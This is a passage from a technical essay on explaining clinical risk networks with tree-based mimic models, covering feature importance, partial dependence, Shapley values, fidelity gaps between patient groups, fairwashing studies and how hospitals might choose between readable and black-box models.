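Friedman expected boosting to reduce this problem, because hundreds of splits give every input a chance to appear. However, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, found that a longer sequence of trees can make it worse. If the first tree happens to split on inhaled volume, it removes only part of the error. The remaining error still has a step at that tree's threshold, which gives inhaled volume a slight advantage over exhaled volume in the next tree. In their simulation with groups of five interchangeable inputs, the leading input's share of its group's importance rose steadily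 as they added trees.

Even inputs that have no effect can be scored as important. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports simulations in which random forests gave pure-noise inputs the highest importance scores when some inputs were more strongly correlated than others.

When the mimics of two teachers rank inputs differently, the teachers may rely on different inputs, or the mimics may have divided the same importance differently among the inputs. To check, the analyst can refit the mimic several times to one teacher's soft labels, using a random subset of the patients and inputs for each tree. Differences between teachers are evidence about the networks only if they exceed the differences between these refits. With the original settings, changing only the random seed is not enough, because every tree is fitted to all the children and all the inputs.

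Adding up importance by day has a similar weakness. In the mortality mimic, days 0 to 3 account for 25%, 31%, 21% and 16% of the total, and static inputs for 7%. Che concludes that early observations are more useful. But many day-3 values were missing and were replaced with averages, which would lower that day's measured importance regardless of its medical value. Day 3 ranked second in the directly fitted trees, which used the same filled-in data, so the order of the days also depends on the model.

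### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The analyst picks a value $v$, assigns it to every patient while leaving the other inputs alone, and averages the mimic's predictions $F$:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(x_i \text{ with input } j \text{ set to } v\big)$$

Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives a curve. Doing it for pairs of values gives a two-input plot, which can reveal interactions.

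Che's curves for the mortality mimic show higher predicted risk at low pH and low base excess, as a doctor would expect. Each plot's axis spans at most about ten percentage points, so no single input changes the average prediction by much. Che reports that the risk rises when pH on day 0 falls below 7.325 and notes that healthy blood has a pH of about 7.35 to 7.45. But the plot is for day 1, and 7.325 is the label in the middle of its axis, so the threshold is approximate at best.

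Che draws more specific claims from the two-input plots. A large fall in the oxygen ratio on day 1 went with a high predicted risk only when base excess was low. Che interprets the combination as a sign that several organs are failing. Low pH also raised the predicted risk more when base excess was low. Che takes this to mean that acidosis from metabolic acids is dangerous, while acidosis from retained carbon dioxide is milder.

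The second interpretation is flawed because the plot combines base excess on day 0 with pH on day 1. A child whose base excess was normal on day 0 may have developed metabolic acidosis by day 1, so the plot can't separate metabolic from respiratory acidosis.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If an input raises the risk by 0.10 for half the children and lowers it by 0.10 for the other half, its curve is flat. Friedman shows that the curve fully describes an input's effect only when that effect adds to, or multiplies, the effect of everything else. Drawing a separate curve for each of a few dozen patients reveals these differences.

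### Patients who could not exist

Taking pH and base excess from the same day would also be a problem, because many of the "patients" in the average would have impossible blood chemistry. The two values together largely determine the carbon dioxide level in the blood, but partial dependence leaves carbon dioxide at each child's recorded value. The plot for the change in the oxygen ratio also averages over impossible cases. If a child's ratio starts at 150, it cannot fall by 200, because it cannot be negative, but the plot includes that child in its average at −200.

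Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where permuting either feature would require predictions about pregnant men. They also trained random forests on two strongly correlated inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The forests' predictions correctly depended on that input alone where there were data, but on both inputs for combinations of values that never occurred in the data. For those combinations, each tree used the prediction from a neighbouring region, and which region it used depended on where its splits happened to fall.

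High fidelity on real patients doesn't remove this problem, because the mimic and the network could agree on every child in the hospital and still give different predictions for impossible combinations of inputs. Their partial dependence curves would then differ. The simplest protection is to draw each patient's curve only over values plausible given the patient's other inputs. Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing an input and refitting the model, which measures how much the remaining inputs can replace it.

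### Individual trees and decision paths

A tree shows exactly which conditions lead to which correction. Che presents the "most important" tree of the mortality mimic:

| Lung injury score, day 0 | Second condition | Third condition | Children | Recorded deaths | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.83 | Oxygenation index, day 1, up to 10.6 | Carbon dioxide, day 1, up to 53.3 | 58.2% | 8.3% | −0.133 |
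| Up to 2.83 | Oxygenation index, day 1, up to 10.6 | Carbon dioxide, day 1, above 53.3 | 4.4% | 29.4% | +0.090 |
| Up to 2.83 | Oxygenation index, day 1, above 10.6 | Mean airway pressure, day 1, up to 18.2 | 2.8% | 33.3% | +0.082 |
| Up to 2.83 | Oxygenation index, day 1, above 10.6 | Mean airway pressure, day 1, above 18.2 | 2.2% | 62.5% | +0.467 |
| Above 2.83 | Base excess, day 0, up to 0.95 | Peak pressure, day 3, up to 25.9 | 2.5% | 9.1% | −0.013 |
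| Above 2.83 | Base excess, day 0, up to 0.95 | Peak pressure, day 3, above 25.9 | 20.1% | 47.4% | +0.322 |
| Above 2.83 | Base excess, day 0, above 0.95 | pH, day 3, up to 7.36 | 1.9% | 37.5% | +0.211 |
| Above 2.83 | Base excess, day 0, above 0.95 | pH, day 3, above 7.36 | 7.9% | 15.2% | −0.095 |

The oxygenation index combines airway pressure with how poorly oxygen reaches the blood, and a higher index is worse. The tree is medically sensible, but a doctor could easily overestimate its role. The leaf value in the sixth row is +0.322, but if Che kept the original learning rate of 0.1, this tree raises the child's predicted risk by only 0.032, and other trees may partly cancel that increase.

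The most extreme leaf, in the fourth row, holds only 7 of the 318 training children (2.2%), so its threshold of 18.2 for airway pressure depends on very few cases. In the fifth and sixth rows, all the children without a day-3 reading of peak pressure share one filled-in value, so they fall on the same side of the threshold.

The tree also shows how partial dependence averages over patients. Friedman gives a shortcut that computes the curve from the tree alone. Where a split uses the plotted input, the calculation follows the matching branch. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of training patients. Base excess does not affect the predictions in the left half of the tree. In the right half, which holds 32.4% of the children, the average leaf value is 0.285 when base excess is low and −0.036 when it is high. Multiplying the difference of 0.321 by 0.324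 gives 0.104, or about 0.010 after applying the learning rate. The plot would therefore show a one-point effect for everyone, although the effect in this tree is about three points for a third of the children and zero for the others.

### What the doctors checked

In 2015, Che and colleagues wrote that expert clinicians had validated their findings, and Che later reported that doctors had corroborated the two-input plots. Che doesn't report how many doctors took part, what they saw or whether any disagreed. Robinder Khemani, first author of the 2009 study of these children, also co-wrote the 2015 paper, so the clinicians' check may not have been independent.

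Such approval shows that the patterns are medically plausible, but it is weak evidence that they are correct, because an experienced doctor can find a reason for many patterns after seeing them. A stricter test would be to mix the real plots with altered ones and ask doctors to pick out the real ones.

Doctors can't tell what to change from a pattern alone, even a correct one. Mean airway pressure is a ventilator setting, and staff raise it when a child's lungs are stiff or oxygen is low. High pressure can predict death because it marks the sickest children. A lower predicted risk of death at lower pressures doesn't mean that turning the pressure down would save a child.

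### Shapley values for one patient

None of these tools readily explains why one child has a predicted risk of 0.6. The usual method for that is to calculate Shapley values, which divide the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For a model with $J$ inputs, input $j$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(J-|S|-1)!}{J!}\Big[f_x(S\cup\{j\}) - f_x(S)\Big]$$

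where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $f_x(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known for this patient. The formula reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with two small trees. Tree A gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Tree B adds 10 to that score for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in it. When the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score in tree B is 25, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90. For that patient, revealing cough first raises the expected score from 25 to 50, and fever then raises it to 90. In the other order, fever raises it to 45 and cough to 90. Averaging each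 symptom's increases over the two orders gives cough (25 + 45)/2 = 35 and fever (40 + 20)/2 = 30.

Two simpler methods get the comparison wrong. One follows the patient's path and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. The other is ordinary feature importance, which describes the whole tree:

| Method | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
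| Shapley values | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Credit along the path | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Feature importance | 33% | 67% | 56% | 44% |

Tree A splits on fever first, and tree B splits on cough first. In this example, both simpler methods assign more credit to the later split, so they give cough less credit in tree B than in tree A, even though its effect is larger in tree B. Shapley values avoid this inconsistency.

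Computing Shapley values directly would mean considering every subset of 109 inputs. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact method for trees, Tree SHAP, whose running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For a mimic with 100 trees of depth 3, each with eight leaves, that product is only 7,200. The values are in percentage points if the mimic predicts probabilities directly, and in log-odds if it predicts log-odds.

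*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of Tree SHAP that treat unknown inputs differently. The path-dependent version weights each branch by its share of the training patients. The interventional version fills in values from a reference group, which can again create combinations of values that no real patient could have. When inputs are correlated, the two versions give different explanations for the same child, so an analyst should report which one the software used.

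### How stable the explanations are

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested explanations of individual predictions on four public healthcare tables. They explained a random forest with Tree SHAP and with LIME, which fits a small linear model around each patient. To measure stability, they added a little random noise to each patient's inputs and summed the changes in the explanation:

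| Dataset | Patients | Change in Shapley values | Change in LIME | Rank agreement of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 26,284 | 0.0002 | 0.048 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.0132 | 0.043 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.0078 | 0.042 | 0.16 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 0.0002 | 0.067 | 0.66 |

Shapley values were more stable than LIME on every dataset. They also added up exactly to the forest's prediction, which Tree SHAP guarantees by construction. On the retinopathy data, the two methods hardly agreed on the order of the leading inputs, even though both explained the same forest. The Shapley explanations were also long. For a typical breast-cancer patient, 14 of the 30 inputs had a value at least a tenth of the largest.

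Qureshi and colleagues added noise even to coded categories, which is not clinically realistic, and no clinician reviewed the explanations. Noise affects a tree only when it pushes a value across a threshold, which is partly why the explanations changed little on average. On the retinopathy and breast-cancer data, the changes varied between patients by more than their average, so some explanations changed much more than the table suggests.

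The ranking of inputs can also change when the explanation changes little overall. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of an approximate Shapley method on credit data. Almost no pairs of explanations differed by more than the set tolerance in overall distance, but 10% to 65% did when compared on their top three inputs. Tree SHAP has no sampling noise, but inputs with nearly equal Shapley values can still swap ranks after a small change.

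Qureshi and colleagues never refitted the forest, and explanations change most when a model is refitted. On breast-cancer data with many nearly identical inputs, Caraker and colleagues retrained boosted trees 50 times on the same patients. The importance rankings, based on Shapley values, had an average correlation of only 0.376. Averaging the values over a varied group of independently trained models raised the correlation to 0.925. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) reports similar instability in neural networks that predict heart disease from six inputs. Blood pressure ranked first in one network and last in others trained on resampled patients. A mimic could match any one of these networks perfectly and still give an explanation of blood pressure's importance that would be reversed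 with another sample.

Averaging over refitted mimics helps show which inputs the network's predictions depend on. It is the wrong choice for explaining a prediction that one mimic made at the bedside, because that mimic may use inhaled volume and ignore exhaled volume. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful to the model, stable across refits and complete all at once. Completeness is the easiest of the three to give up, because a report to doctors can list "breathing volume" or "acid balance" as one item and leave the inputs within each group unranked.

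## Finding where a fidelity loss makes an explanation wrong

An explanation read from the mimic describes the mimic accurately, but it applies to the deep network only for patients to whom both models give nearly the same risk, and only if both calculate that risk from the inputs in the same way. An analyst can compare the risks for each patient, but comparing how the models calculate them is harder, because two models can agree on every patient on record while depending on different inputs.

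### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanatory model can never have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanatory model that matches the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the original model.

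That conclusion is too strong for a hospital that runs both models, because staff can compare the two predicted risks for each new patient and see which explanations are among the doubtful 10%.

Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model can make almost the same predictions as the original from completely different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

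Neither objection applies to a mimic that has replaced the network. Its trees produce the risk that the doctor sees, so they explain that risk whatever the network would have predicted. Rudin's reasoning allows for this, because the complaint is about explaining one model with another. But this defense covers only the mimic's own predictions. It doesn't support claims about what the network learned, such as a list of risk factors "discovered by deep learning".

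When a mimic makes the predictions itself, a loss of fidelity matters only if it makes those predictions worse. Checking this requires recorded outcomes.

### A missed subgroup

A high R² can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose a network lowers the log-odds by 1.0 for the 6% of patients who share some combination of conditions. (Liu and Yang planted flaws in their stroke models that included shifts of this size, in 6% to 13% of patients.) Assume that the rest of the variation in the network's log-odds has a variance of 1.5 and is unrelated to being in this group, and that the mimic reproduces all of it but misses the shift.

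The mimic still gets the overall average right, so it lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.06. Its log-odds are then 0.94 too high for each patient in the subgroup and 0.06 too low for everybody else. If $q$ is the subgroup's share of patients, $d$ the size of the shift and $V$ the remaining variance, the fidelity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{q(1-q)d^2}{V + q(1-q)d^2} = 1 - \frac{0.0564}{1.5564} = 0.964$$

| | Subgroup is 6% of patients | Subgroup is 13% of patients |
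|---|---|---|
| R² over all patients | 0.964 | 0.930 |
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Error for each patient in the subgroup | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mimic's risk where the network predicts 40% | 63% | 61% |
| R² within the subgroup | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The overall figures in the middle column are good, with a mean absolute difference of 0.11, which is smaller than the average Liu and Yang measured for either kind of surrogate. But a doctor who asks why the network gave one of these patients a risk of 40% will receive reasons that add up to 63%. The explanation also leaves out the one thing that sets these patients apart in the network. If the shift is a mistake, the people best placed to notice it won't see it in the explanation.

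Rank correlation within the subgroup would not reveal the error. Every prediction there is off by the same amount, so the mimic ranks these patients in the same order as the network does.

A mimic can easily miss such a group. Six percent of 318 training children is 19, so a minimum leaf size of 20 would prevent any tree from giving them their own leaf. A list of ten rules might leave them out because the shift accounts for less than 4% of the variance.

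More generally, if $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is the variance of the network's log-odds, the root mean squared error in a group that makes up a share $q$ of patients can be as large as

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(t)}{q}}$$

Even with an R² of 0.99 and a variance of 1.56, a group making up 2% of the data could have an error of 0.88. An analyst can use the same calculation to find the largest error that a reported R² allows in the smallest group that matters.

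The overall R² also depends on the hospital's mix of patients. If the same two models are used at a hospital where the subgroup makes up 30% of patients, R² falls from 0.964 to 0.84, although the explanations for the subgroup were just as wrong at the first hospital.

### The same predictions from different inputs

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still give the wrong reasons for a model's outputs. In their example, two inputs always take the same value. The original model classifies people by whether the second input is at least zero, while the explanation uses the first input instead. The model and the explanation agree on everybody, but the explanation names an input that the model never uses.

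In intensive care, treatment makes many inputs closely correlated, though seldom identical. Suppose a network raises a child's predicted risk when oxygenation is poor. Staff raise the airway pressure as oxygenation worsens, so a mimic could use the pressure instead. If the network's log-odds are linear in oxygenation, and the correlation between the two measurements has a magnitude of 0.98, the mimic reaches an R² of 0.98² ≈ 0.96.

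Then the unit adopts a protocol that limits airway pressure, which weakens the correlation between the two measurements. If their spreads stay the same and the correlation drops to 0.8, R² falls to 0.61. At 0.5, it falls to 0.02. The mimic now assigns moderate risks to some of the sickest children, because their pressure no longer reflects how sick they are. A falling R² after a change in practice therefore suggests that the mimic may have relied on a stand-in. High fidelity does not rule this out, because the two inputs may still be closely correlated.

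There is some evidence that models with similar predictions usually have similar explanations. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) fitted many surrogates to computer simulations and compared them in pairs. Pairs with more similar predictions also had more similar Shapley values, with a correlation of about 0.85. But an analyst can usually vary each input to a simulation separately. Hospital records rarely allow this, and when inputs are correlated, models with similar predictions can have different explanations.

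### Some groups get less faithful explanations

In practice, fidelity does differ between groups of patients. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* includes a test on 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network to predict death from 49 inputs, then fitted an additive model and a small decision tree to each. These are the gaps in fidelity between men and women, in percentage points. AUC here measures how well the mimic separates the patients whom the original model classified as dying from the others, whatever their true outcomes:

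| Original model | Mimic | Gap in AUC | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Additive model | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Neural network | Additive model | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Neural network | Decision tree | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The logistic regression's own AUC differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes, so its tree mimic was much more uneven than the model it described. The 8.1-point gap needs some caution because the AUC for each sex depends on a small number of people. The test set held about 2,100 stays, and a model of a rare outcome classifies few patients as dying. Agreement, by contrast, can understate differences, because two models that both predict survival for nearly everyone will agree on nearly every patient.

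Gaps were larger on records of law students in five racial groups. For the worst-served group, the tree's agreement with the neural network was 11.5 points below average, and the additive model's was 13.5 points below. The worst-served group was not always the smallest, so an analyst cannot find it by looking at group sizes.

The researchers also prove that the gap between two groups' average predictions differs between the mimic and the original model by the difference in the groups' average residuals. Suppose a network predicts an average risk of 20% for boys and 15% for girls, while its mimic predicts 20% and 18%. The average residual (mimic minus network) is 0 for boys and 3 points for girls, so the gap is 5 points in the network but only 2 in the mimic. Anyone judging the network's fairness from the mimic would underestimate the gap by 3 points.

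No simple remedy worked reliably. Giving the groups equal numbers of training examples seemed to help the tree that imitated the intensive-care network, but it widened the gap for the tree that imitated the logistic regression. After the network itself was trained to treat men and women more alike, the tree's gap in AUC was 4.1 points, compared with 3.0 before.

### Surrogates built to mislead

The freedom to choose among equally faithful mimics also allows deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote three explanations of it with fidelities of 97% to 99%. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one explanation:

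| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and criminal record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with criminal record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Here "criminal record" means earlier jail time and missed court dates, which the students had named as the most relevant inputs but the model did not use. Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 10% and 70% is too large to explain by chance alone. When six other students could question the model interactively, including about race and gender, only one trusted it.

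Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the deception with a program that searches for rule lists that minimise a weighted sum of disagreement with the original model, unfairness and length. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable prediction. On income data, one rule list agreed with the original on 90.8% of people and reduced unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058. Gender fell from the second most important input to the last. On data about reoffending, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

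A more worrying follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested four datasets and several kinds of original model. Logistic-regression surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness kept a fidelity above 81% on the hardest dataset and above 90% on the other three. They did about as well on people outside the data used to fit them, so testing on a fresh sample would not expose them. Many also remained faithful when the researchers replaced the original model with another. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all sufficiently faithful surrogates instead of relying on fidelity. A wide range gives a dishonest provider more room to choose a surrogate that makes the original model look fair.

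Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, found a better signal. They treat the original model's classifications as the truth and compute the surrogate's error rates separately for each group. A deceptive surrogate has to make different kinds of error in two groups to hide a gap between them, such as flagging too few people in one and too many in the other. A surrogate that isn't built to deceive tends to have similar error rates across groups. When the researchers also required the deceptive surrogate to avoid this pattern, it could no longer reduce the gap below 10 percentage points.

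Their analysis also shows that a mimic built without intent to mislead usually understates unfairness. Suppose a network flags 30% of one group and 10% of another. In both groups, the mimic flags 90% of the patients whom the network flags and 5% of the rest. It then flags 30.5% and 13.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore treat large differences in fidelity between groups as grounds for suspicion but not as proof. Their experiments concern counterfactual explanations, not mimics. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would alter a prediction. They found selective reporting very hard to detect afterwards, and recommend setting the procedure in advance.

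Hospitals should take that advice even if nobody intends to deceive. An analyst who fits ten mimics and shows doctors the one that looks most medically sensible makes the same kind of selection. The doctors' approval is then weak evidence about the network.

All these tests depend on the provider answering honestly about the original model. A vendor could show an auditor different risk predictions from the ones it gives at the bedside. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking a sample of answers against a second source, even an unreliable one. With 127 checks and a source of about 94% quality, the test had a 70% chance of detecting a provider that manipulated 32% of its answers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The obvious second source for a hospital is its own log of past bedside predictions.

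### Locating the disagreements

To find where a mimic's explanations fail, the analyst first calculates residuals, the network's log-odds minus the mimic's, for patients not used to train either model. The analyst then averages the residuals within each clinically important group, such as an age band, a sex, a diagnosis or patients with missing measurements, and within combinations of two such groups. The signed average shows a consistent shift, like the −0.94 in the example, but large positive and negative residuals can cancel out, so the analyst also averages their absolute values.

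The average residual in a subgroup can understate the network's shift for those patients. Suppose the subgroup consists of patients with two independent conditions, each present in 24.5% of patients, so that 6% have both. A mimic without interactions cannot represent the shift, but it can lower the risk a little for each condition separately. The average residual in the subgroup is then only −0.57, while patients with just one of the conditions have residuals of +0.19. The overall R² rises to 0.978. Liu and Yang ran into this problem when designing their checks and switched from the average residual to the subgroup's coefficient in a regression that also includes all the separate inputs, which recovers the full shift.

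The analyst may not think of the right groups, so the next step is to fit a small tree to the residuals. A tree of depth two or three gives each region a readable description, such as "over 75 with atrial fibrillation". Some differences will always appear, so the analyst should grow the tree on half of the held-out patients and keep only the regions whose residuals persist in the other half.

The tree also needs to be fitted to the absolute residuals. In the two-condition example, as with the earlier one-split trees, the signed residuals average zero in every group defined by a single condition, so the program does not make a first split. The absolute residuals average 0.28 among patients with one particular condition and 0.09 among those without it, so the program can split on that condition first. Alternatively, the analyst can search combinations of conditions directly. Liu and Yang's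 script tested combinations of up to three conditions that covered between 2% and 50% of patients.

Once the analyst has found a region where the mimic and the network disagree, a simple change may fix it, such as adding a rule for that region, allowing deeper trees or having the network label more patients of that kind. The analyst then repeats the search, since a refitted mimic can lose accuracy elsewhere.

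### Varying one input in both models

Residuals on real patients cannot show whether the two models agree for the same reasons, because inputs in the data are correlated. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that observational data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions. To find out whether the models' reasons match, the analyst has to change the inputs and see how each model responds.

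The procedure is to vary one input at a time for a few dozen real patients and plot both models' log-odds. In the pressure-protocol example, changing the oxygen ratio moves only the network's prediction, and changing the pressure moves only the mimic's. One such plot is enough to show that the mimic has substituted pressure for the oxygen ratio, which could not be seen from its R² of 0.96.

The altered patients must remain plausible, for the same reasons as in a partial dependence plot. Hinns and colleagues also cite work in which researchers built models whose predictions were discriminatory for real people but not for the unrealistic cases that common explanation methods generate.

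When two inputs are so closely linked that plausible patients never differ in only one of them, the test cannot distinguish their effects, and the explanation should list them as one item.

### Refitting the mimic

Refitting the mimic to the same labels helps check explanations for single patients as well as feature importance. If 20 equally faithful mimics explain one patient's prediction differently, the choice of explanation came from the fitting and not from the network. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the general problem. A "Rashomon set" contains all models whose error is within a small margin of the best, and two of these models may explain the same prediction differently.

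Refitting the mimic also helps to diagnose the residuals. If a group's residual changes sign from one refit to the next, the cause is noise, and averaging the mimics or labelling more patients should help. A residual that stays near −0.9 in every refit means that this kind of mimic cannot represent a pattern in the group, or that its settings suppress the pattern, and correcting it requires a different mimic.

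Agreement among the 20 refitted mimics is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all have the same maximum depth and leaf size. They can all miss the same subgroup, and they may all use the same stand-in. Comparing them with the network one input at a time is still necessary.

### Withholding the explanation

Some disagreement will remain, so the last safeguard checks each patient's predictions. The software runs both models and shows the mimic's explanation only if their log-odds differ by less than a set amount. In the first example, a limit of 0.5 would withhold the explanation for every patient in the missed subgroup and show it for everyone else. When the explanation is withheld, the doctor would still see the network's risk estimate, with a note that no reliable explanation is available.

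The limit should depend on how doctors use the predicted risk. Where low risks are common, a limit in percentage points may be more sensible than one in log-odds.

With a stricter limit, the hospital would withhold more explanations. The analyst's surrogates in Liu and Yang's study differed from the neural networks by an average of 0.30. If those differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, a hospital with a limit of 0.5 would withhold about 18% of the explanations. The hospital should also track how often it withholds explanations in each group of patients, because a rule that looks neutral could leave one group with hardly any.

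If the mimic is a single tree, each leaf can have its own warning about fidelity. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe a tool that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what would have to change for a different result. They stress that the answers apply to the original model only as far as the tree is faithful to it. They define fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the original model gives the same classification there. A hospital could print that figure beside each rule, but it is an average, so even at a leaf with 95% agreement, the tree and the network may disagree about a particular patient. When the network is available, it is safer to compare the two models' predicted risks for that patient.

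Even when the mimic's predicted risk closely matches the network's, some of the reasons it lists may be wrong. If the mimic attributes part of a child's risk to airway pressure, but changing the pressure doesn't change the network's prediction, the software should withhold that reason even if the two predicted risks are identical.

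## Deciding between the mimic, the network and a directly fitted model

A hospital that has trained a network can use it to make predictions, use a mimic in its place, or fit an interpretable model directly to the recorded outcomes. If it uses the network, it can run a mimic alongside to explain the predictions, or give no explanations and rely on checking predictions against outcomes.

| Choice | Result that would justify it | Result that would rule it out |
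|---|---|---|
| Readable model fitted directly | On new patients, it comes within an acceptable distance of the network | The network stays well ahead after the analyst has tuned the readable model and improved its inputs |
| Mimic replaces the network | It predicts outcomes better than a tuned direct model of the same kind and size | It predicts no better than the direct model, or does badly in an important group |
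| Network predicts and mimic explains | The network predicts better than any readable model, and the mimic follows it in every important group and responds to the same inputs | The mimic misses a subgroup or relies on a stand-in |
| Network predicts without explanation | The network is clearly ahead and predicts well on the hospital's own recent patients | Nobody can check the outcomes, or they depend heavily on treatment that the model will change |

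The directly fitted model should come first, because the analyst needs it as a baseline for the other three.

### Setting the acceptable loss

The hospital should decide how much accuracy it would give up for a readable model before it sees the results. AUC is a poor unit for this, since doctors act when a risk passes some threshold $p$. Net benefit counts the alarms at that threshold among $N$ patients:

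$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{N} - \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

Doctors who act at a risk of 20% accept four false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm offsets a quarter of a true one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die. The network flags 70 of them and 150 survivors, for a net benefit of 70 − 150/4 = 32.5 true alarms per 1,000 patients. A ten-rule list flags 68 of them and 158 survivors, for a net benefit of 28.5. Choosing the list is therefore equivalent to losing four true alarms per 1,000 patients. A committee can weigh that loss against the benefit of a readable model more easily than it can weigh a difference in AUC.

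### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin rejects the idea that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She argues that when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does. Rudin counts boosted trees among the complex models, so a mimic made of 100 boosted trees would not meet her standard for interpretability.

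She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of readable models. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the models, correcting the data and trying again. The ten-rule list for length of stay could be improved in the same way, because it uses a questionable count of diagnoses.

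Short models are also less prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries are wrong, over half of all forms contain a mistake. At that error rate, 67% of patients would have at least one error among the 109 inputs of the Los Angeles models, compared with 10% for a model with ten inputs. Automatic transfer from monitors should lower the error rate, but an error would still be several times more likely with 109 inputs than with ten.

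In intensive care, the evidence for Rudin's claim is mixed. Dingle (2023), in *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, compared readable and black-box models on MIMIC-III and found that the black boxes raised AUC by 0.0185. Dingle calls this a tangible improvement, but in the same thesis treats results within 0.02 of each other as similar when reporting that some models did about as well with only 1% to 5% of their inputs.

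Some gaps are larger, such as GRU-D's lead over boosted trees in predicting death within the next day. Hourly measurements become "meaningful features" only after somebody has chosen good summaries of them. Rudin's claim therefore justifies trying a readable model first, with carefully built inputs, but a hospital can't use it to predict how that model will compare with the network.

### The asthma rule

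The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia study, which Caruana (2017) recounts in *Transparent ML*. About 10% of pneumonia patients died, and the researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The researchers decided the networks were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

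The pattern was real because doctors considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Patients with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that their risk is lower only if they receive this rapid treatment, which they might lose if a model classified them as outpatients. Suppose 5% of them die with intensive treatment and 15% would die at home. A model that correctly learned the 5% risk would send them home and triple their risk.

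Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using additive models that include a few interactions. Because each input has its own curve, they could see the asthma effect and remove it without rebuilding the model. Caruana's later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), list similar effects for chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways. Caruana considers the model good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

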